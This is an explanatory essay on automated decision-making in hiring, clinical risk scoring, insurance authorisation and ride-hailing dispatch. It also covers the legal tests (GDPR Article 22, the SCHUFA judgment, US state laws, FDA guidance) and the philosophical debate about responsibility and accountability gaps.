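# Automated decisions in hiring, medicine and ride allocation: who is accountable

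## How algorithms screen applicants, advise on patients and assign trips

Automated decision-making means using software output to decide, wholly or largely, what happens to a person. Employers use it to choose whom to interview, hospitals to identify patients at risk, health insurers to sort payment requests, and ride platforms such as Uber to assign trips to drivers. It raises the question of who is accountable, meaning who must explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Often one company builds the software, another runs it, and an employee may or may not review the output. Finding out who did what requires tracing a system from its inputs to its outcome.

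Here are three ordinary cases. A graduate applies online for a trainee post at a large company, answers some questions, uploads a CV and gets a rejection by email the next morning. A nurse opens a patient's record and finds a warning that the patient may soon deteriorate. Some weeks later, when the patient is recovering in a nursing home, her insurer's software estimates that she will need sixteen days there. A driver parked near a station gets a trip offer on his phone. It shows the fare and a pickup three minutes away, and he has a few seconds to accept.

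The graduate, the patient and the driver are the affected persons. The developer (EU law says "provider") builds or sells the system, and the deployer (the employer, hospital, insurer or platform) uses it on people. Large ride platforms are often both. A reviewer is someone the deployer assigns to check the output before or after it takes effect. The nurse can compare the warning with the patient in front of her. The graduate cannot tell from the email whether there was a reviewer. Nobody checked the driver's offer before it reached his phone.

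### From application to shortlist

Screening often starts with a simple rule. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. Some began with "kill questions", which the report's *Key findings* chapter describes as yes-or-no questions about matters such as the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. A wrong answer ends the application. The software applies a condition that the employer wrote, without making a prediction.

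The next step is prediction, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides into stages. Parsing software first extracts job titles, dates and skills from the CV and the job description, which is hard because CV layouts vary so much. If the parser misses a skill, every later stage may miss it too. A second program then turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. Older systems counted shared keywords instead, which made them easier to inspect but poor at recognising synonyms. The system then computes how close the CV is to the job description, often using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Alternatively,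 the deployer asks a large language model directly for a recommendation. Ranking the results produces a shortlist, which goes to a recruiter.

Workday, a US company whose platform handles applications for many employers, gave a similar account of its Candidate Skills Match tool in an age discrimination lawsuit. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Employers can switch the tool off.

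A score is a number or grade that software assigns to a person to estimate something such as suitability or risk. A threshold is the value at which the person's treatment changes. Software can score applicants without a CV. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, screened by a vendor called pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to compare the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job with random profiles from its own database. An applicant's score, between 0 and 1, therefore in effect measured how closely they resembled the employer's current staff. Applications scoring below 0.5, on average 41.8% of the total, were marked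 "do not recommend". The vendor designed the games and the method, while the employer influenced the scores mainly by choosing which employees were used to train the model.

A language model's verdict on an applicant depends heavily on how the deployer words the request. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs and asked for verdicts in several forms, including shortlist-or-reject, a score from 0 to 100, and a ranking. The score that best separated a model's "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so a score of 60 would suggest shortlisting with the first model but rejection with the other two. For a software job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers deleted three required qualifications, yet the same model shortlisted every version when asked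 for a yes or no. When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of the four picked it less than half the time when it came first.

Recruiters mostly see the top of the list. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that candidates who score below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter can look at them. In other cases, a person issues the rejection. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter describes an employer whose system grades candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review them all, but in practice concentrated on the greens and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. Legal tests determine whether a glance is enough to make the rejection a human decision.

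Every threshold produces two kinds of error. If a positive result means "recommend", a false positive is an unsuitable applicant the system recommends, and a false negative is a suitable one it does not. An interviewer has a fair chance of noticing an unsuitable applicant, but nobody at the company meets the suitable applicants who scored below the threshold, so the employer learns little about how often the system misses them.

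### Advice to clinicians and forecasts for insurers

The most common product in hospitals is a risk score inside the electronic health record. The US government's health-technology office, ONC, lists predicting readmissions, detecting disease early and recommending treatment among the typical uses. The developer trains a model on the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. The model uses a current patient's age, test results, vital signs and earlier admissions to estimate the probability of an outcome. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the clinician sees a warning on screen.

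To illustrate the effect of that threshold with invented figures, suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients on the wards will deteriorate. At a high threshold, the system flags 100 patients, of whom 40 deteriorate. The other 60 are false positives (warnings about patients who were fine), and there are 10 false negatives (patients who deteriorated without a warning). If the hospital lowers the threshold so that the system flags 250 patients and catches 47 of the 50, it misses seven fewer patients but raises 143 more false alarms. Each false alarm takes up staff time and makes the next warning easier to ignore. The right setting depends on how bad each kind of error is, and someone at the developer or the hospital has to decide that before any particular patient arrives.

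Image-reading software learns pixel patterns from scans that specialists have labelled. For each new scan, it returns a probability of disease or outlines a suspicious area for the radiologist to inspect. Some hospitals also use such software to reorder the queue so that radiologists read likely emergencies first. This affects patients even when the software makes no recommendation about them, because a scan wrongly placed at the bottom waits longer.

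A language model takes in the patient's notes and a question and produces text, such as a list of possible diagnoses, a summary or a proposed treatment. There may be no score and no threshold to adjust. An error is a wrong or missing sentence, and the clinician has to spot it while reading.

Insurers use software to help decide whether to pay for care. In the United States, many treatments need prior authorisation, which is the insurer's agreement before the care takes place. The National Health Law Program's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance* describes a growing use of AI in payment decisions on care that the patient's medical team has recommended. Some of these tools only check whether the paperwork is complete or whether a record meets written clinical criteria. Others forecast how much care to expect. A forecasting tool can take the diagnosis, age and mobility of the woman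 in the nursing home, find how long similar patients stayed, and predict that she will stay sixteen days.

That number is based on how long other patients stayed. It cannot account for causes of slow recovery that are missing from the data, and past stays may have been too short or too long. It is fairly harmless as a planning estimate, but when the insurer's staff treat day sixteen as the point to stop payment, a patient who needs twenty-five days loses coverage too early.

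Insurers report using or considering software far more to approve requests than to refuse them. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises what 93 companies told the insurance regulators of 16 US states. Among the 76 that sell individual major medical plans, 52 said they used or were considering AI to approve prior authorisations, and 9 said the same for denials. This difference is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because if software approves the easy requests at once and passes the rest to staff, it still determines which patients get a quick approval and which face a sceptical reviewer.

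### From ride request to driver

The simplest way to assign trips is to give each rider, in order of request, the nearest free driver. Computer scientists call a method of this kind greedy, because it takes the best option at each step without regard to later ones. According to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, the company worked like this in its early days. It now waits a few seconds, collects the requests and drivers in an area, and matches the whole batch together. Take two drivers and two riders, with these pickup times in minutes:

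| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 | 3 |
| Driver B | 3 | 9 |

Rider 1 requests a trip first. Greedy matching sends driver A, who is 2 minutes away, and leaves rider 2 with driver B, who is 9 minutes away, for a total wait of 11 minutes. Batched matching compares both possible pairings and sends B to rider 1 and A to rider 2. Each rider waits 3 minutes, for a total of 6. This adds one minute to rider 1's wait and cuts six from rider 2's.

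Let c(i,j) be the time driver i needs to reach rider j, and let x(i,j) be 1 if the two are paired and 0 if not. The software looks for the set of pairs that minimizes the sum of c(i,j) × x(i,j) while serving every rider and giving no driver more than one. Ten drivers and ten riders can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. A standard procedure, the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all.

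Engineers chose the quantity to minimise and the length of the wait. Those choices and the locations of the four people determined that driver A went to rider 2, and no person chose that pairing. If the goal were instead to make as many pickups as possible within two minutes, the greedy pairing would be better, because it achieves one and the batched pairing achieves none. Driver A would then get rider 1's trip, which might pay more or less than rider 2's.

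Real dispatch systems consider more than time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the Chinese platform DiDi, describe the usual industrial sequence in *GenMatch*. At fixed intervals, the platform collects the open orders and available drivers, and discards pairs that are too far apart or break some other rule. For each remaining pair, models estimate how likely the driver is to accept, and how likely the passenger and the driver each are to cancel afterwards. A handwritten formula combines these estimates into a weight, and a solver picks the best set of pairs for the batch. The GenMatch system replaces the models, formula and solver with one neural network trained on past trips, and DiDi has tested it in five cities outside China. It is meant to serve aims including short pickups, completed trips and platform revenue. The network learns how to trade these aims off against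 each other, so an engineer can no longer point to the line of a formula that does this, as was possible in the older design.

The driver then sees the offer, with a price that other software has calculated, typically from distance, expected time and local demand. If he declines, the rider waits longer. The UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue* puts the delay at about ten seconds per driver on average, so twelve refusals in a row add about two minutes. This is one reason platforms try to predict whether a driver will accept.

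Software continues to evaluate the driver after the trip. It averages passengers' ratings and searches location traces, cancellations and payments for patterns that resemble fraud. This search can produce false positives, in which an honest driver is flagged. A low average or a fraud flag can lead to deactivation, meaning that the driver's account is suspended or closed and he loses access to work. The use of software for a manager's tasks, here assigning work, setting pay, rating and dismissing, is usually called algorithmic management.

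### How common these systems are, and why organisations adopt them

The figures for hiring are the least certain. Bommasani and colleagues repeat an earlier estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Resume Genius, which sells a tool for writing CVs and so has an interest in the subject, polled 1,000 US hiring managers for its 2026 report. According to Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% named screening or ranking. CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the share of hiring managers using AI in at least one stage had reached 87% in the company's surveys. Much of the gap between 90% and 35% probably comes from wording, since a keyword filter is an algorithm but many managers would not call it AI. The ICO cites a survey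 of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% reported fully automated rejections.

AI use is better documented in hospitals. ONC found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into the health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Healthcare Dive reports that the share was 86% among hospitals belonging to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. Generative AI, which includes language models, was in the records software of 31.5% of hospitals in 2024, and a further 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Among the insurers that Humphreys describes, 92% used AI, planned to or were exploring it. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) puts the share already using it at 84%. Both figures count fairly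 simple statistical models as AI.

Ride platforms assign trips by algorithm because automatic matching is the service they sell. Milder forms of algorithmic management have spread well beyond these platforms. In the OECD's *AI and work*, 90% of US managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with 76% to 81% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

The most obvious reason to automate these decisions is volume. One employer in the ICO's report receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places, and the positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied drew an average of 2,404 applications each. Uber counts millions of people on its app at any moment, too many for a dispatcher to pair. Cost is nearly as obvious a reason. Health-system executives surveyed in 2026 were adopting AI in response to staff shortages and financial pressure, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system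 AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. Employers also told the ICO that they filled posts faster and kept new staff longer, and some credited the software with finding the right people. The ICO reviewed their procedures but did not check these outcomes.

Algorithms are also attractive because they are consistent. A fixed model with a fixed threshold treats the last applicant of the day like the first, which a tired recruiter may not. But it also repeats its mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company. If one of these models rejected an applicant at one company, it would also reject them at any other company that used it.

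## When a score counts as a decision

The manager who glanced at the red-graded applicants before rejecting them could say that every rejection was a human decision. The employer has good reason to agree, since many legal duties apply only when software makes the decision. If the grades were only advice, the employer may not have to explain how the software worked or review any of the rejections. Developers benefit in the same way from calling a product "support".

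Software advises when a person looks at the case, considers the output and chooses. It decides when the output takes effect without anyone choosing, as when a kill question ends an application. Filtering lies between the two, because the output determines which cases a person looks at. A filter advises the recruiter about applicants near the top of a list, but usually ends the applications of those near the bottom. Legislators and courts have drawn the line between advice and decision in different places, and filters are much of the reason it is difficult to draw.

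### "Solely" automated

The best-known test is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affects them. The preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

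Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an employer can't escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on each rejection, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Token involvement does not count. The reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. A quick look at a red grade would probably fail this test, but an applicant can't easily find out how long anyone looked.

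### The SCHUFA judgment

The manager worked for the organisation that used the grades, but in a German credit case one company produced the score and another acted on it. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay loans and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

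In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, the judges held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision. They reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has a legal or similarly significant effect.
2. The GDPR does not define "decision". Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person, and the preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". The word is therefore broad enough to cover calculating a score.
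3. SCHUFA produced the score by profiling, which means evaluating a person by automated processing of personal data. This was common ground.
4. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly.
5. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing that score is a decision under Article 22.

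The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information about the logic involved that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might have to, but it generally does not have that information, so OQ would have a right she could not enforce against either company.

The judges also ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains. Its wording, "the right not to be subject", might otherwise suggest that people have to object before they have any protection.

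The main objection is that this turns every influential number into a decision. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Scoring and the CJEU Decision on SHUFA* uses the image of a Pandora's box. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, makes the more specific point that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. An exam mark or a driver's average rating also influences what other people do, and whoever calculates it may have no say in how they use it.

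The judgment is narrower than this suggests, because the conclusion depends on the fourth premise. A score does not play the "determining role" the judges described if a bank considers it alongside income, savings and an interview, and often overrides it. But the judges set no figure for how often a lender must follow a score, and that frequency is imperfect evidence anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants. If its loan officers would have refused 960 of them from the same files without the score, the score changed at most a few dozen outcomes. If they would have refused only 300, it changed hundreds. The refusal rate is 98% in both cases, but the bank clearly draws strongly on the score only in the second.

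The objection is partly right. Whether a scoring company makes decisions now depends on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know. The same score can be a decision at one bank and advice at another. That is awkward for the company, but if what counts as a decision depended only on who takes the last step, any organisation could avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from someone else.

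The reasoning does not automatically apply to hiring software. SCHUFA was a controller, the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A developer that scores applicants only on an employer's instructions is normally a processor. The employer is then the controller for both the score and the rejection, and cannot claim that another company made the decision. The roles are less clear if the developer also uses applicants' data for its own purposes.

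### "Substantially assist" and "materially influence"

US legislators have often chosen looser phrases than "solely". New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a bias audit before employers use software to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, software meets that description only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgment. A score that counts for 40% alongside two criteria at 30% each is therefore covered. If the employer, who chooses the weights, counts all three equally, the score is not covered, although it may still settle many close cases.

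Colorado's test is harder to avoid in this way. Its new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies when software is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, insurance and health care. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), software meets this test when its output is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. People affected by such decisions will have rights to notice and review.

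Colorado's law excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a human reviewer, provided it produces no score, ranking, prediction or other inference that materially affects the outcome. This gives employers a reason to replace numerical scores with written summaries. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification may do as much damage as a low score. The state's attorney general, who may issue rules on "materially influences", could clarify whether such an omission is an "inference".

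California's test is narrower. Its rules on automated decisions, which also begin to apply on 1 January 2027, cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). A score that a recruiter seriously weighs could therefore be covered in Colorado but not in California.

### Whether a clinician can check the advice

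US medical-device law has a different test, based on what the software lets its user do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from this definition, on four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

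The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance last revised on 29 January, explains how the agency applies these conditions. To allow independent review, it recommends telling clinicians which inputs the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. One example is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its use is not urgent, but the FDA treats it as a device because clinicians cannot see which variables led to the suggestion or judge whether the training data resemble their patients.

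The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. It assumes that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice, and it expects more automation bias in such cases, meaning that people accept a system's output when their own evidence should lead them to reject it. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can escape active regulation, but a program that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours cannot. The boundary between these cases is unclear. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not explained when a decision is "time critical".

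The 2026 guidance is more permissive in one respect. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to stay outside the device rules, according to Hooper Lundy, a health-care law firm. The FDA now says it will not enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense medically, since adding poor options to a list helps nobody, but a single answer may be easier to accept without checking.

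If software is found to be a device, its developer is subject to FDA oversight, which can include review before sale. The finding does not mean that the software decides anything, but the incentive is similar, because a developer that can present its product as checkable advice avoids that oversight.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and the recruiter opens only the top 500 files. The applicant in 700th place was rejected on the ranking alone, so Article 22 probably applies. The employer could reply that the recruiter chose where to stop, but the recruiter made that choice without assessing the people in the remaining files. The recruiter did read the file of the applicant in 300th place, so Article 22 probably does not apply to that applicant. New York's rule would cover the ranking because it was the only criterion for the lower half.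 Colorado's wording probably protects both applicants, since a place near the middle of the list can hurt someone's chances even if the recruiter reads the file. The FDA has no role in hiring, and its test would be a poor fit because a ranking that came with every CV and clear reasons could pass even though nobody looked at half of the CVs.

The second case is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse sees the alert, examines the patient and may ignore it. As long as she uses her own judgment, Article 22 does not apply. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the alert would begin to look like a decision if nurses on the ward started treatment after nearly every alert without much further thought, but not if they dismissed most alerts as false alarms. The FDA guidance lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device because it gives a specific and urgent diagnostic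 output, even if the nurse is free to ignore it. Colorado's wording would fit the alert as well, but organisations subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are largely exempt. All these tests work better for a patient who gets an alert than for one whose sepsis the software misses, because in the second case there is no advice for the nurse to accept or reject.

The matching of a driver to a trip is solely automated, even though the driver can decline the offer. Human involvement under Article 22 means involvement by someone acting for the organisation, and nobody at the platform reviewed the match. Nor does declining let the driver claim a better trip that went to someone else. The dispute is therefore about whether the match has a significant effect. A single offer may change his earnings by a few euros, but thousands of them largely determine his income. Courts in Amsterdam have had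 to consider this question. SCHUFA adds little, because the platform both calculates the match and acts on it. New York's law does not cover trip offers, and Colorado's excludes low-stakes or routine decisions, which a single offer may well be. The offer would not qualify as advice under the FDA's standard, because the driver has only a few seconds to respond and cannot see how the platform chose him.

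| Test | Ranking with an unopened lower half | Sepsis alert | Trip offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably a decision for the lower half | Not a decision if the nurse judges for herself | Solely automated; significance in dispute |
| SCHUFA reasoning | The scoring itself may be a decision | Depends on how closely nurses follow alerts | Adds little |
| New York City | Covered | Outside the law | Outside the law |
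| Colorado | Probably covered for everyone ranked | Wording fits, but most providers are exempt | Probably outside if routine |
| FDA | Outside its remit | Device | Outside its remit |

A deployer can influence several of these answers without changing the software. An employer could have someone open every file for a few seconds, but that would be useless if a court examined what the person actually did. It could also give a score the same weight as two other criteria, which might work in New York but would probably fail in Colorado.

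### Changes to Article 22

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". European regulators had already said roughly the same about token reviewers. Anyone applying the definition must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

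The Act's larger change is to remove the general prohibition on qualifying automated decisions for most personal data. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An employer may therefore use ordinary CV data to reject applicants automatically if it has a lawful ground for using the data. It must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The manager's glance still matters in Britain, mainly because it determines whether the employer owes applicants these safeguards. The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit.

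The European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Its draft replaced the "right not to be subject" with a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It also changed the contract exception. At present, an applicant can argue that automatic rejection is not "necessary" for a contract if staff could have read the applications. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could be necessary even if a person could have made it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

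The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) explains that their later draft, from May 2026, kept much of the Commission's rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject", the wording on which the CJEU based its prohibition. The draft moved the point about contracts to the preamble, which can guide interpretation but is not binding in the same way. It also tasked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, with specifying criteria for profiling decisions. Barczentewicz, whose organisation supported much of the Commission's reform, thinks this gives the regulators too much power.

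The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes how the position treats personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but not Article 22, so the May draft is only a rough guide to what the governments now want. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments that members of the European Parliament have proposed to the data protection changes. Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations on a final text can begin only after that. Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply.

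## What an accountability gap is

Someone still has to answer for the result of a decision even when software clearly made it, or came close to making it. An accountability gap occurs when a decision harms or wrongs a person who then cannot make anybody answer for it. The idea grew out of a philosophical debate about "responsibility gaps", in which people often disagree because they mean different things by responsibility.

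### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated some of these meanings with a story, which Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) retell in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. A captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts him of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the lives and property lost.

The captain's drinking helps explain the wreck, so he is causally responsible for it. He is to blame only if he also had a duty to keep the ship safe, which came with his job, and was able to do so and to know the relevant facts. If he drank because of an extreme anxiety disorder, he may have caused the wreck without deserving full blame. Someone is legally liable if the law requires them to pay compensation or accept punishment. The employer is liable here, although it may have done nothing wrong.

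Accountability is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) quote this definition, by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They apply it to politicians and civil servants, but it fits an employer before a tribunal or a doctor before a medical board just as well. All the parts are necessary. A ride platform that tells a driver why it closed his account is still not accountable if he cannot take that explanation to anyone with the power to judge it.

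People can be accountable without being to blame. A surgeon whose patient dies in a properly performed operation may have to explain herself to an inquiry, which then clears her. People can also be to blame without being accountable, like a manager who throws away applications from people with foreign names and is never found out. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* describes accountability frameworks as systems of rules through which institutions encourage or sanction behaviour, and contrasts them with everyday praise and blame. An organisation can make somebody accountable, though not blameworthy, by adopting a rule about who has to explain what to whom. So somebody may still be accountable for what a system did even if nobody is to blame for it.

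### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, he writes, the operating manual tells the operator what to expect. An operator who follows the manual is in control and answers for the results. If the machine does something outside the manual, as when a candle explodes, the manufacturer answers instead. Matthias thinks that machines that learn upset this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

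1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so nobody who made or runs it has enough knowledge of, or control over, what it does in a particular case.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold any of them responsible for what it does in that case.
4. Society cannot do without such machines.
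5. Cases in which nobody is responsible will therefore become more common, and morality and law have to find a way of dealing with them.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory.

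Premise 1 needs at least one amendment. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but we hold him responsible because he had control when he decided to drink. Philosophers call this tracing. If it works for drivers, it should work for an employer who had no control over one applicant's score but did choose the software, the threshold and the amount of checking. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. He says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He regards this as a different point, but it may well be the one that matters to the person harmed.

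In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener challenges the premise more directly. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask what happened and what care he took, and he owes them an answer. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Those who build and use hiring software have a duty to guard against discrimination, and those who build and use diagnostic software have a duty to guard against misdiagnosis. They can owe an explanation even if they were careful and could not have predicted the error.

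Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not count this as genuine moral responsibility. That hardly matters for accountability, because the parents want an explanation from the driver, and an explanation is the first thing Bovens's definition requires. Knowledge and control seem more like conditions for being blamed than for having to explain oneself.

Premise 2 fits fewer systems than one might expect. For example, kill questions do not learn, and pymetrics trained its hiring models before using them to score applicants. But a fixed model can still be opaque. Matthias points out that people can only test how a neural network behaves, not read what it has learned, so nobody can say in advance which suitable applicants it will miss.

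They can, however, measure how often it misses people. Matthias argues that such rates don't help with responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will. This is probably the weakest step in his argument. If a hospital knows that its warning system misses one in five patients who deteriorate, it can decide whether to lower the threshold and how often nurses should check on patients who have triggered no warning, without knowing which patients the system will miss.

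In another of Matthias's examples, a program looks for lung cancer cells in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias concludes that holding the programmer responsible for a false alarm would be unjust. Blame may be unjust, but the programmer decided which error was worse, can explain why, and could defend the choice to a medical regulator.

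Matthias also dismisses the suggestion that a human expert should check each diagnosis, because the program exists for places where there isn't one. This is fair for a remote clinic. But he extends the point to cases in which supervision is impossible "for economic reasons", and those are different. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 places could pay people to read them all. Giving up control to save money is a choice, and people usually have to answer for their choices. (Whether a reviewer would catch the errors is a question for experiments.)

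As for premise 4, no dispatcher could pair millions of riders and drivers by hand, but employers chose trainees long before they had scoring software.

A narrower version of Matthias's conclusion still holds. There may be nobody to blame when using a system was reasonable and no careful person would have foreseen or prevented the harm it caused. Such cases surely exist, but showing that a given case is one of them takes some investigation.

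### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one kind of gap, and they distinguish four.

In a *culpability gap*, something goes wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) give an example from hiring in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Herbert, a personnel manager, turns down an applicant called April because she is a Black woman. He is plainly to blame, and she can take legal action. Suppose instead that his company uses a fully automated system, which ranks April last, perhaps because of her race and sex, and drops her from the process. If nobody intended this and nobody could have foreseen it, there may be no one she can fairly blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on having an excuse will take less care, that victims will find it harder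 to get compensation, and that the public will look for a scapegoat.

In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor may diagnose a patient with a disease based on software output, when neither she nor the developer can explain what in the scan led to that result. The gap exists even if nobody has done anything wrong and the diagnosis is correct, because the patient still cannot find out why his doctor believes it.

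A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Suppose a state health insurance programme hires a company to write software that sets patients' hours of home care. One patient's hours fall from 40 a week to 25. Her caseworker did not choose the new figure and cannot explain it, and the company says its formula is a trade secret. In the past the caseworker would have used her own discretion to set the hours and could have told the patient her reasons. Much of that discretion now belongs to programmers and data analysts, whom the patient never meets and whose work courts and legislatures rarely examine. A private insurer could do the same, but the state acts in its citizens' name, so they have a claim to know how it uses its power.

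The *active responsibility gap* concerns duties that people have before anything goes wrong. Engineers at a ride platform might change the matching rule to shorten the average pickup time without asking how the change affects drivers' incomes, because nobody has told them that asking is part of their job. Another engineer might know she should raise the problem but lack the independence or the nerve to do so when her manager wants the update out by Friday.

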